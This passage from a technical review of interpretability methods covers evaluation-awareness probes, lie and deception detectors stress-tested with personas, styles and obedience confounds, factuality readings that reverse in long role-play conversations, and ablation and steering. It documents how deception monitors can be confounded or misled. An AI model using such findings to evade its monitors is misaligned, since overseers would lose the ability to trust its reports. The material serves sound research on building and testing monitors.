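The wording of matched pairs can also change the direction. Noël wrote six ways to present a prompt as an evaluation and six ways to present it as deployment, then tested ten models with up to 7 billion parameters on identical tasks framed with all 36 combinations. Directions from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs of wordings averaged 0.37. Each direction is a difference of means, so the low cosine doesn't come from weights that cancel noise.

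Noël attributes 27% of the variance in the directions to a part they all share, 40% to the evaluation wording and 32% to the deployment wording. By these figures, two directions that share neither wording would have a cosine of about 0.27. The cosine with the common part would be 0.52 for a direction from a single pair of wordings and 0.83 for an average over all 36 pairs. Averaging over wordings is therefore much more useful than adding tasks. Even the common part may not be evaluation awareness, because it could reflect any meaning that the six evaluation wordings share.

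Wording can reverse a finding. Noël kept the evaluation wording fixed and measured the correlation between probe score and model size across four Qwen2.5 models. It was +0.94 with one deployment wording and −0.82 with another. Two published studies disagree about the sign of this relationship, and both of their results fall within Noël's range. Four models are very few for a correlation, but the slopes were similar when Noël divided the test prompts in half, so they are not just noise from the choice of prompts. Heidari and colleagues' directions should be less sensitive to wording if their 16 pairs vary it enough. A similar problem arises in brain imaging when the localizer task requires an extra process that the other tasks don't.

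### True and false answers under one persona

A model playing a flat-earther will write that the Earth is flat, although it gives the correct answer when responding as an ordinary assistant. The statement is false, but the model may not be trying to deceive anyone. A detector of false content should therefore flag the statement, even though a detector of deceptive intent need not.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected such statements from 15 personas, including a medieval physician, a conspiracy theorist and a wizard from *Harry Potter*. They asked three models 1,486 questions, once as a helpful assistant and once in a persona, and kept only questions where the assistant was right and the persona wrong. They count the persona's answers as lies because these contradict what the model says as an assistant, and because users see the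 same falsehood whatever its cause. Their tests therefore measure whether a probe detects false content. A probe that fails them could still detect an intent to deceive.

Initially, the system prompt (the instructions placed before the conversation) indicates whether an answer is true, because every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true one follows the assistant prompt. To separate truth from the prompt, the researchers inserted both the true and the false answer after the same persona prompt. In a further check, they inserted both after the assistant prompt.

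They tested eight earlier probes, one in two versions. These fill the first nine rows of the table, above their new probe. The table gives each probe's AUROC for ranking true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B. The last column comes from a separate test in which the true answer violates a formatting instruction.

| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the persona prompt | Both after the assistant prompt | True answer disobeys |
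|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.766 | 0.070 |
| True and false statements, chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.976 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.819 | 0.170 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.602 | 0.069 |
| Characters with a reason to be honest or deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.893 | 0.393 |
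| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.991 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest DolusChat responses | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.986 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", answered yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.881 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", answered yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.090 | 0.956 |
| The new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 0.978 | 1.000 |

Cooney's "Did you lie?" probe ranked the same answers almost perfectly after the assistant prompt and mostly backwards after the persona prompt. A true answer fits the assistant prompt but is out of character for a flat-earther, so the probe may partly track whether an answer fits its prompt.

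The last column supports this. In one example, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two possible replies are "(13)", which is true but disobedient, and "[11]", which is false but obedient. All but one of the earlier probes mostly ranked the obedient falsehood higher. The exception ranked answers backwards in two of the other three columns, so its 0.956 here should not count as a success. In terms of the αz + βc example, an AUROC near 0 shows that obedience affects the score more than truth does. An AUROC near 1 shows that truth affects it more, but obedience may still have an effect. Adding the replies "[13]" and "(11)" would let researchers measure both effects.

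Two further tests separate truth from other cues. In one, a scoring rule and worked examples reward wrong answers, so the false answer is always more probable than the true one. In the other, the model plays a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 is 13, but is free to answer either way. Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests. The failures also depend on the model. The DolusChat probe scored 0.032 on the obedience test in Llama but 0.989 in Gemma 3 27B, so a confound found in one model can't be assumed to exist in another.

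To train the new probe, von Klinski and colleagues added questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. For example, the model is told to answer "No" to every question and is then asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. "Yes" is the true answer, but it violates the instruction and is very improbable. Adding such examples to true and false statements in chat format raised the AUROC after the persona prompt from 0.885 to 0.976. The perfect score on obedience is less impressive, because the researchers designed the training data to remove that cue.

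The new probe still has weaknesses. In Gemma 3 27B, it scored only 0.693 on the wizard's answers after the persona prompt. The three tests also don't cover every confound. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three tests but only 0.171 after the persona prompts.

Obedience is much like the button press in brain imaging, and instructing a model to answer wrongly is like reversing the buttons. The probability of an answer is more like difficulty, because an improbable answer may be harder for the model to process.

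### Changing the style of the answers

Kumar (2026) varied style separately from deception in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*. Kumar told four Gemma 3 models to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely, then trained probes on the last token of each answer. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998. Kumar next added an instruction about style and collected 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers in each of eight styles: pirate, Shakespearean, childlike, academic, slang, robotic, poetic and sarcastic.

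Style alone can't predict the label in this test, but it can disrupt whatever the probe relies on. The average AUROC across the eight styles was 0.652 for the 1-billion-parameter model, 0.759 for 4 billion, 0.609 for 12 billion and 0.485 for 27 billion. Kumar suggests that larger models follow style instructions more closely and so overwrite the narrow stylistic cues that the probe learned. These cues are like the visual features that accompany a category in brain imaging experiments.

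Kumar then added answers in four of the styles to the training data and tested the probe on the other four. The average AUROC on the unseen styles was 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the 27-billion-parameter model. Kumar concludes that the earlier collapse was "entirely a training-distribution artifact".

That conclusion is too strong, because Kumar also moved the probe for the largest model from layer 27 to layer 34. A probe trained without the extra styles averaged 0.485 on the four unseen styles at layer 27 but 0.921 at layer 34. Almost nine tenths of the total improvement from 0.485 to 0.983 therefore came with the change of layer. Varied training data also helped, particularly with sarcasm, where it raised the AUROC from 0.793 to 0.932.

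Kumar also checked whether the probes detect uncertainty, since lying might make a model's next-token predictions less certain. Kumar applied the model's output layer to the activations at the probe's layer and computed the entropy of the predicted tokens, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely. Across four models and three datasets, the correlation between probe score and entropy was never stronger than 0.454. Removing the part of the score that entropy predicted lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004. This is like using each person's response times to control for difficulty in brain imaging. The results make this kind of uncertainty an unlikely explanation for the probes' performance, but the check covers only the variation in entropy within these datasets.

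The models did not always follow the instruction to lie, so between 29% and 41% of the answers labelled deceptive may have been correct. This accident allowed a better test of what the probes detect. The probe for the 27-billion-parameter model scored 1.000 on confirmed lies and 0.998 on the other answers labelled deceptive, and the probe for the 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.998 and 0.999. The probes therefore detect the instruction to lie, or an intention that follows from it, rather than the falsehood of the answer. A fully crossed design would also include answers that are wrong by mistake under the honest instruction.

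Kumar's comparison with a text-only classifier doesn't resolve this. The classifier's AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.56, close to chance, so the wording of the answers predicted the labels poorly. The classifier can't have seen the system prompts, because the instruction in them predicts every label and it would have scored much higher. The activations can contain information about that instruction even though the text of the answers doesn't.

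### How to build a crossed test

A researcher starts by listing the properties that could predict the label in the localizer task. These might include layout, length, topic, the instruction, the expected answer and how probable the text is. The researcher can often find more by examining the probe's errors, such as the list question that the evaluation-awareness probe misclassified.

The next step is to create examples that pair each value of the concept with each value of every cue. If the concept and its n cues each have two values, crossing them all at once takes 2ⁿ⁺¹ combinations, or 64 for five cues. Crossing the concept with one cue at a time needs far fewer examples but can miss effects that appear only when cues occur together. Each combination should include material from several sources, with some sources kept for testing. Otherwise a probe can succeed by recognising the source,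 as Devbunova's balanced probe may have done.

The researcher then fits the probe with equal weight on every cell. For a difference of means with evaluation (E) or deployment (D) context and benchmark (B) or casual (C) format, this gives

θ = ½[(μ_EB − μ_DB) + (μ_EC − μ_DC)]

The first difference removes anything that benchmark format adds equally to both contexts, and the second removes anything that casual format adds equally to both. If format changes how the model encodes the context, the two differences will point in different directions, so the researcher should compare them before averaging.

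Results should include every combination of concept and cue, along with a classifier given only the cue. Devbunova's usual probe was 99% accurate on the two datasets it was trained on and 51% accurate on all four. A rule that labels every benchmark-format prompt an evaluation would score 100% and 50%. The close match shows that the probe is tracking format. Comparing the probe instead with a random direction or a classifier without access to the cue would have made it look much better than it is.

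## Readings taken while the context changes

A crossed test compares prompts prepared in advance. In a conversation, the context grows with every message, so a monitor with a fixed probe may read the same kind of statement after very different text. Lampinen and colleagues tested how this affects a factuality direction, mostly in the chat version of Gemma 3 27B.

### How a factuality reading changes sides

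The researchers collected yes/no questions, half of which had "yes" as the factual answer. Some were about general facts, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", or about the model's identity. Others were about the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences). They added each question to the context twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activation at the answer. They then trained a logistic regression on 90% of the general questions to predict whether an answer was factual.

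When they told Gemma that it was opposite day and showed it two reversed answers, their first direction placed the factual answers to unseen general questions on the non-factual side. A direction for ethics reversed in the same way. The first direction might have been tracking the answer Gemma was expected to give, which normally matches the factual one. The researchers therefore added questions asked under the opposite-day prompt to the training data and used the resulting direction in their main experiments.

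They summarised its readings as a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(factual answer) − φ(non-factual answer)]

where φ is the probe's score and the sum runs over the questions. The margin is positive if the answers are mostly on the correct sides and negative if they have changed places. A shift that raises or lowers all scores equally cancels out, so a negative margin can't come from a moved threshold.

The first conversation was a published dialogue about a model's consciousness. In the second, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The researchers inserted both scripts into Gemma's context as if Gemma had written them. In both, the margin for general facts stayed roughly the same, while the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative. The result was similar when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself,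 keeping the user's messages as close to the original as they could.

Gemma's own answers changed too. The table shows how often they matched the researchers' labels.

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
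| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

Whether a model has experiences is disputed, so the chakras questions give clearer evidence of a reversal. An obvious safety check is to test the probe inside the chakras conversation, but a researcher who did so using only general facts would miss the reversal and conclude that the probe still worked.

The probe's readings on general facts stayed stable partly because of how the researchers chose the layer. They picked the one where the probe did best on unseen general questions, including after the conversations. But the choice of layer doesn't explain the reversal for topic questions, which appeared at nearly every layer where factuality was decodable. The researchers also tried contrast-consistent search, which uses no labels and looks for a direction that gives opposite readings to the two answers. After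 the long conversations, directions found this way often did worse than chance even on general facts.

The changes were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and small in the 4-billion-parameter model. This could be an effect of size, or the smallest model may make less use of a long context. Qwen3 14B also reversed on opposite day, but the researchers couldn't test it on the consciousness questions because it was at chance on them before any conversation began.

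The effect of steering could also reverse. For the steering experiment, Lampinen and colleagues fitted another direction at the token before the answer, where it predicted whether the factual answer was "yes". Adding this direction made Gemma say "yes" more often when there was no conversation in the context, but less often after the chakras conversation. After the consciousness conversation, the effect was much the same as with no conversation.

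Perhaps the direction still represented a claim as true, but Gemma was now playing a character who denies true claims. However, this explanation also predicts some reversal after the consciousness conversation, where only 36% of Gemma's answers matched the labels. The experiment also doesn't show whether Gemma uses the direction from the main results, because that direction came from a different token.

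### Why the reading might reverse

A fixed mixture of truth and Gemma's planned answer can't explain why the probe's margin reversed after the chakras conversation. Let z be +1 for the factual answer and −1 for the other one, and let b be +1 for the answer Gemma would give and −1 for the other. Suppose the probe's score is αz + βb, with both weights positive. In ordinary prompts, b usually equals z. On opposite day, b usually equals −z, which makes the score (α − β)z, so a probe that separates the answers correctly in both settings must have α greater than β. After the chakras conversation, Gemma answered every chakras question wrongly, so b was again −z. The score should therefore have had the correct sign, but the actual margin had the wrong one.

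But training on opposite-day questions may not have made the probe robust in general. As the role vector example showed, a probe trained on two settings can add together two separate encodings. If Gemma encodes truth in a special way on opposite day, the probe could have learned that encoding without becoming more robust in other contexts. This would fit the finding that directions trained with and without the opposite-day questions reversed in much the same way.

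There are at least three explanations for what changed:

- The feature changed its value. Gemma came to represent the false claims about chakras as true, and the direction reported this correctly.
- The direction stopped tracking the feature. Gemma still represented the claims as false, but encoded this differently.
- Gemma took on a role. The direction tracks what is true according to the character that Gemma is playing, and the character changed.

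Training a new probe on labelled chakras questions wouldn't distinguish the three explanations. If the two answers have swapped places along the old direction, the new probe can reverse that direction and succeed whichever explanation is right. Training the new probe on general facts inside the conversation and testing it on the chakras questions would be more informative. A second test would change who is speaking without adding any evidence about the topic.

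| Explanation | New probe trained on general facts in the conversation | Change of speaker |
|---|---|---|
| The value changed | Gets the topic questions backwards | Little effect |
| The direction stopped tracking the feature | Gets the topic questions right, if the new encoding covers both kinds of question | No clear prediction |
| The model took on a role | Gets the topic questions backwards | Reading follows the speaker |

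The original probe still worked on general facts in the conversation, which is evidence against a new encoding of truth for all subjects. The encoding may still have changed for the conversation's topic alone. If the new encoding were at right angles to the old direction, the margin would have fallen to about zero, so a clearly negative margin requires the encoding to be at least partly reversed.

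Lampinen and colleagues ran something close to the second test, using a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. After a few turns, the factuality reading swung back and forth depending on which part Gemma was playing. Gemma's assessment is unlikely to have changed with every message, so this supports the role explanation. But each change of speaker also brought new arguments for that speaker's side, and a reading that followed the most recent text would swing in the same way. Having both speakers make the same neutral remark before the question would distinguish the two explanations.

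Two other results fit the role explanation. The readings hardly changed after a science-fiction story, requested by the user, about a civilisation inside the sun. A story about a conscious model named Gemma changed them more, but still much less than the conversations did. However, the stories differed from the conversations in format as well as in whether Gemma had a role. In the other experiment, the researchers ended the chakras conversation by telling Gemma that it was being evaluated and inserting a reply in which it criticised its earlier messages. The margin for chakras questions moved substantially back towards the correct side but didn't fully recover. The margin for general facts fell at the same time, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly, so a margin can change without much change in the answers.

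The role explanation and the change of value are hard to separate if Gemma has no representation of truth apart from its role. To look for such a representation, a researcher could train a probe on many conversations in which characters assert false things, then test it on a new conversation about a new subject. If the probe succeeded, that would mean the original direction had been tracking the character's position while Gemma still encoded the truth elsewhere. Von Klinski and colleagues' success with unseen personas makes this seem possible, but they tested single answers, not long conversations. If the probe failed, the truth might still be encoded at a different token or in a form that a linear probe can't read.

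### Task representations that come and go

In the main experiments of the conversation study, the researchers read the activation at the answer. To follow it through the text in between, they would have needed to know whether a representation persists from one token to the next. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied this for representations of the task a model is doing, in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*.

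Their prompts never name the task, so the model has to infer it from examples such as "Q: true A: false", where the task is to give the antonym, and then answer a new question. The researchers studied the formatting tokens that all the tasks share: "Q", the colon after it, the line break, "A" and the final colon before the answer. They first trained a linear classifier on the activations at these tokens to identify which of 14 tasks the prompt contained. They then copied the activation at one token into another prompt that had no examples, replacing the activation at the same position and layer, to test whether this made the model do the task. They call a representation "transferrable" if it does, which is different from a probe transferring to a new dataset.

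After at least one complete example, the classifier identified the task almost perfectly from every formatting token. But copying an activation into a new prompt restored the task reliably only when the activation came from the final colon. For the other tokens, accuracy was close to zero on most tasks. The same pattern appeared in Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and, with some exceptions, in three Qwen3 models.

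Vocabulary could have helped the classifier, because a list of countries and capitals uses different words from a list of antonyms. The researchers therefore also tested it on nine tasks that select or rearrange words from the same vocabulary, such as choosing the first word or reversing the list. Accuracy remained high, so vocabulary doesn't fully explain the result.

The classifier also worked on a token it wasn't trained on. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, a classifier trained on all the formatting tokens except the final colon was then tested at that colon. It correctly identified every task with a single answer and 75% of the list tasks (chance was about 3%). So a classifier can learn to recognise a task from tokens whose activations can't make the model perform it, and still recognise the task at the one token whose activation can. Its output would look the same in both cases.

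A template made from activations at the final colon could mislead in the opposite way. It might match strongly at each colon and weakly between them, even though the model keeps information about the task throughout. Similarly, Dijkstra and colleagues' classifiers for imagined pictures depended on when the researchers had measured perception.

A task representation can be short-lived in longer answers. Some prompts required a different task for each word, such as translating the first into French and giving the antonym of the second. Copying the activation at the colon usually restored only the first task. To restore later tasks, Li and colleagues had to copy the activation at the comma before the relevant answer. This produced the right next answer in 20% to 46% of cases, depending on the model, compared with less than 1% when they copied the colon's activation to the comma.

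Each experiment copies a single activation, so it may miss representations that the model spreads over several tokens or layers. In two tasks that required counting colours or fruits, even copying the activation at the final colon recovered less than half of the accuracy that Gemma reached with 32 examples. Some activations also worked better when the researchers copied them to a different position. For example, the activation at the colon after "Q" could partly restore a task when they copied it to the final colon. Finding no effect at a token is therefore weaker evidence than finding one.

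### Following a concept while the model copies a sentence

In canonical template tracking, researchers look for a pattern from a localizer during another task. The closest parallel is an experiment in Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025), which tested whether a model can control what it represents internally while it writes something else. The prompt tells the model to write out a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". A second version tells it not to think about the word.

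The template comes from a separate prompt, "Tell me about aquariums", which serves as the localizer task. Lindsey recorded the activation at the last token before the reply and subtracted the average for 100 other words:

c = x(aquariums) − mean of x(other words)

The subtraction removes what all these prompts share, such as being a request for information. Lindsey made 50 concept vectors this way and measured the cosine between each vector and the activations at the tokens of the copied sentence. Vectors for unrelated words provided a baseline, much like the neutral pictures in Wimber and colleagues' memory experiment.

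In all the Claude models Lindsey tested, the reading was above this baseline when the model was told to think about the word, and higher than when it was told not to. In most models, the reading was above the baseline even when the model was told not to think about the word. The difference between the two instructions usually appeared in the second half of the layers and varied a great deal from one word or sentence to another. The reading often jumped at particular tokens with no obvious pattern. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had nearly the same effect as telling the model to think about it.

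In newer models such as Claude Opus 4.1, the reading fell back to the baseline by the last layer, but in all the Claude 3 models it stayed above the baseline. Lindsey suggests that the concept is "silent" in the newer models and closer to an impulse to say the word in the older ones. Lindsey also raises the possibility that newer models are more certain of the next word in the sentence, so that the representation of that word masks everything else in the last layers.

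In July and August 2026, two groups repeated the experiment with open models, using similar concept vectors. One tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, ranging from about 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. Its baseline was the range of cosines for unrelated words. Every model's readings exceeded this range when it was told to think about the word, and were near the range, though often slightly positive, when it was told not to. The difference between the two instructions had no clear relationship with model size. Lindsey had found larger differences in older Claude models, but those models differ in many ways besides size and capability.

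The other group tested 25 models and compared each instruction with a prompt that gave no instruction about thinking. It counted only trials where the model copied the sentence correctly. Telling a model to think about a concept raised the reading in nearly all models. When a model was told not to think about the concept, the reading was about the same as with no instruction, and almost never lower. Most models could also raise or lower the reading when asked to think about the concept at an intensity between 0 and 4.

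The baseline of unrelated words tests whether the reading is specific to one concept, and the baseline prompt without an instruction tests whether the instruction made any difference. A reading could pass the first test and fail the second if the sentence itself was related to the concept.

### Why Gemma 3 needed a mean subtraction

The group that tested 14 models at first got very noisy results for Gemma 3. A few dimensions of Gemma's residual stream have extremely large values that dominate any cosine. Suppose the concept vector has length 1, with a component of 0.1 along a dimension where every activation is 100. The rest of the concept vector lies along a second dimension, where the activation is 5 when the model is told to think about the word and 1 when it is told not to. The rest of the activation has length 10 and is unrelated to the concept.

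| Instruction | Cosine with the raw activation | Cosine after subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Think about the word | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| Don't think about the word | 0.11 | 0.10 |

In the raw activations, the large dimension contributes most of both readings, so the difference between them is hard to see until 100 is subtracted from that dimension. The group estimated the mean for Gemma from 50 prompts that asked only for a copied sentence and mentioned no word to think about. A mean taken from the "think" prompts would have contained some of the concept, and subtracting it would have removed part of the effect.

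The other models gave clear results without this step. Building a concept vector also involves a subtraction, but it removes the average of the localizer prompts, so it doesn't correct the large dimension in the target activations. Subtracting a mean doesn't remove variation in that dimension between tokens or prompts, which could still produce a false difference if it were related to the instruction.

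The group that studied 25 models used the projection of the activation onto the concept vector instead of the cosine. In the example, the projections are about 15 and 11. The large dimension adds 10 to both, so subtracting one from the other removes its contribution. One drawback is that a projection grows with the length of the activation even if the direction stays the same.

### A held thought or a word in the prompt?

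The word "aquariums" appears in the prompt whether or not the model is told to think about it. Attention could carry the word forward to later tokens in both cases, and Lindsey considers this unsurprising. A reading above the baseline for unrelated words is therefore little evidence that the model is holding a thought. The difference in readings between the two instructions is better evidence, because both prompts contain the word.

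Lindsey also tested prompts that mention the word positively or negatively without asking for anything, such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums". These produced a much smaller difference or none, and the group that tested 14 open models found the same. So the effect depends on an instruction or incentive. But these comparisons don't show how high the reading is after a bare mention, since two readings can be equal and both high.

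*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces a method that scores each word in a model's vocabulary by how much an activation would, on average over many contexts, push the model towards saying that word at some point. In this test on Claude models, the concept almost never had the top score without an instruction, but often did when the prompt said to think about it. It had the top score less often, but still sometimes, when the prompt said to ignore it. Merely mentioning the concept could raise its score almost as much as an instruction to focus on it. If the same is true of concept vectors, much of the difference between "think" and "don't think" may come from the negative instruction lowering the reading.

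The same work has better evidence that the model represents more than a repeated word. Researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the highest-scoring word at several layers was "orange". When they told it to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared at that point in later layers and "seven" in still later ones. None of these words was in the prompt, so the model must have computed them rather than copied them through attention. The order of the layers suggests that at least part of the calculation took place during the copying, although the model could have done it while reading the instruction and then carried the results forward.

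This method and the concept vectors mostly measure different things. The researchers split each concept vector into a part that their method can express with a few words and a remainder. The first part typically contained only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance, so its cosine with the whole vector is about √0.065, or 0.25. If an instruction changed only this part of the activation, projecting onto the full concept vector would capture about a quarter of the change. A concept vector could therefore give a weak reading even when the instruction strongly affects what the model is ready to output.

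When models in the 25-model replication were told to think about the concept only at the beginning, middle or end of the sentence, many raised the reading in that part, most reliably at the end. The word is in the prompt throughout, so its presence alone doesn't explain the timing. None of the models could limit the effect to a particular layer when asked.

Lindsey proposes that the instruction may mark the word as worth attending to, so that attention carries more of it to the sentence. A mechanism this simple is plausible because the effect appears in models with fewer than a billion parameters, but neither replication traced the attention involved. It is also unclear whether this would count as holding a thought. A model has to represent its instructions to follow them, and the concept vector may be picking up "the topic to think about is aquariums". The model also has to represent the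 instruction not to think about aquariums, perhaps along another direction, so a low reading doesn't show that the concept is absent.

After the localizer prompt "Tell me about aquariums", the model is about to discuss aquariums, so the template may also include a plan to use the word. Subtracting the average for other words removes the general plan to answer, but not the plan to say this particular word. Lindsey acknowledges that the vectors may carry meanings other than the intended concept.

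A design like Wimber and colleagues' could separate some of these explanations. Every prompt would contain two words, with an instruction to think about one and not the other, and half the prompts would reverse the words' roles and order. Being present in the prompt would then affect both words equally. To separate thinking from mentioning, a researcher could use two localizers, as González-García and colleagues did. One template would come from prompts with an instruction to imagine the concept without saying it, and the other from prompts that only mention the word. Fitting both templates to the copied sentence would show which one accounts for the reading. The prompts should also describe some concepts without naming them, as in "the large glass tanks where people keep fish", because a template for the word should then match less well than a template for the idea.

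## Interventions on what the probe reads

A probe can decode information that the model never uses, because later layers may ignore the direction that carries it. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

In 2021, Elazar and colleagues proposed a method for this called amnesic probing. They trained a linear probe to decode a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations of BERT. They then removed the probe's direction θ from every activation:

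x′ = x − (θ·x / |θ|²)θ

This makes θ·x′ zero for every text. Another direction may still reveal the property, so they trained a new probe on what remained and repeated the procedure until linear probes failed. They then measured how much worse BERT became at predicting missing words and compared this with the effect of removing random directions. An ordinary probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much BERT's predictions depended on the property.

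Removing a probe's direction can damage a model's performance even if the model doesn't use the property the probe was trained to predict. In the famous-places example, the probe's direction is (2, 3.6), and a true sentence about a famous place has the activation (1, 2). Removing the direction leaves (−0.08, 0.05), which erases almost all the information about fame. A model that used only fame would change its output, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that it used truth.

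### Ablation, steering and swapping

Researchers can intervene in three ways on a direction taken from another task. The table lists what an effect of each intervention during the target task would show.

| Intervention | What the researcher does | What an effect shows | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Removes a direction or sets units to zero | The model needs something encoded there | General damage to the model |
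| Steering | Adds a direction | The model responds to the direction | Activations that no real text produces |
| Swapping | Copies an activation from a run on another text | Some difference between the two texts matters at that point | The copy carries every difference between the texts |

Setting units to zero is the crudest of these interventions. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) point out in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that activations are seldom zero, so a drop in performance may only mean that the later layers received an input unlike any seen in training. Replacing a unit's value with its average over many texts is less disruptive. Swapping activations uses values that the model has produced, although a swapped activation may still fit badly with the unchanged ones around it.

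Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, tested steering in 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. To make a direction for Paris, for example, they subtracted the average activation on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about Paris. They added this direction, at a chosen strength, to the activations on neutral prompts and measured whether words for Paris became more probable relative to words for Tokyo. As controls, a direction for Tokyo had to have the opposite effect, and random directions had to have none.

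In the Qwen3 models, adding each raw direction at the same nominal strength changed the activation by anywhere from 12% to 27% of its length, depending on the model. Wu and colleagues therefore set the strength as a fraction c of the activation's length:

x′ = x + c|x|·θ/|θ|

The effect grew with the steering strength c at first, then declined as stronger steering degraded the model's predictions. It also depended on the layer. With one layer and strength fixed in advance, 25% to 88% of concepts passed all the controls in five Qwen3 models. When the researchers used more concepts and chose the layer and strength on a separate set of them, 71% to 100% passed. A failure to steer at one layer and strength is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use a direction.

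Swapping can avoid the choice of strength. Let x₁ and x₂ be activations from two texts in the target task, one true and one false. A researcher can change only the part of x₁ that the borrowed probe reads:

x₁′ = x₁ + ((θ·x₂ − θ·x₁) / |θ|²)θ

The probe gives x₁′ the same score as x₂, so the score stays within the range that real texts produce. If this partial swap changes the output nearly as much as copying all of x₂, the direction from the localizer task captures most of what affects the output at that point in the target task. If only the full swap changes the output, the model uses something there that the probe misses.

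### A language localizer for models

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied the human language localizer to language models. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 nonwords. A unit was one number in a layer's output activation, so a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation had 131,072 units. For each unit, they computed a t-statistic for the difference between sentences and nonwords, then selected the units with the highest values.

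They then ablated the selected units by setting them to zero, and tested ten models on three sets of language tasks, two of which mostly test grammar. Ablating 0.125% of the units lowered performance by 0.8 standard deviations (d = 0.8), while ablating the same number of random units gave d = 0.1. With 1% of units ablated, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct continued "The quick brown fox" with "of An O of An O of". With random units ablated, it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog."

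The localizer clearly finds units that matter, but the models produce gibberish without them, so it is hard to tell what the units do. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units can't understand its input and so fails at any task given in words. In people, by contrast, damage confined to the language areas can leave arithmetic and reasoning largely intact. The units did respond more to sentences than to equations or computer code, but that is a decoding result, and the ablations don't show that the models use the units more for language than for math or code.

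Random units may also be too weak a control. A few dimensions of the residual stream can have extremely large values, as in Gemma 3, and setting one of these to zero could disrupt everything the model does. In a model with 131,072 units, a random 0.125% is 164 units, which would include a given dimension in at least one of the 32 layers only about 4% of the time. The localizer could select the same dimension in many layers if its value differed slightly but reliably between sentences and nonwords. A better control would be random units whose typical values are as large as those of the units the localizer selects.

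Hanna and colleagues instead looked for language mechanisms by swapping activations. For each of ten tasks, they searched five models for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that can do the task by itself. One typical task is to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. To test a circuit for this task, they replaced all activations outside it with those from a run on "The key on the cabinet" and checked that the model still behaved as it did on the original sentence.

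Circuits for different grammatical tasks shared few parts, which counts against a single language network like the one in the brain. However, each grammatical circuit performed better on other grammatical tasks than on tasks that require reasoning or knowledge. This transfer test for mechanisms suggests that grammatical tasks have something in common despite the low overlap.

### Localizers for reasoning and for other minds

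AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried two localizers for other human brain networks. The first contrasts hard and easy arithmetic to find the multiple demand network. The second is for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe or want. It compares ten stories about a person who holds a false belief to ten about an outdated photograph, map or sign. Both kinds of story describe something that no longer matches reality, but only the false-belief stories require thinking about a mind.

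In 3 of 10 models, ablating the arithmetic units hurt performance on hard mathematics problems more than ablating random units did. In 4 of 10, ablating the theory-of-mind units had a comparable effect on performance on questions about false beliefs.

Ten stories of each kind are very few for choosing among more than 100,000 units. Even if no unit distinguished the two kinds, about 1% would have a t-value above 2.55 by chance, and a localizer that always takes the top 1% would select those units. Saxe and colleagues called this selection problem voxel-sniffing. Testing the units on new tasks keeps the noise from counting as evidence, but the ablation would then remove nearly random units.

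In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with 11 language models and 5 models that also process images. They used three theory-of-mind benchmarks and three that include mathematics, and they scored the answers the models wrote instead of comparing the probabilities of the options. Ablating the top 1% of units did not hurt performance significantly more than ablating random units or the units with the lowest activation. On one mathematics benchmark, ablating the lowest units hurt performance significantly more than ablating the top ones.

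The lowest units may be a poor control. If the ranking kept the sign of the contrast, they would be the units that respond most strongly to easy arithmetic, and a model could well need those units to solve mathematics problems. But this wouldn't explain why intervening on the top units did no more damage than intervening on random ones.

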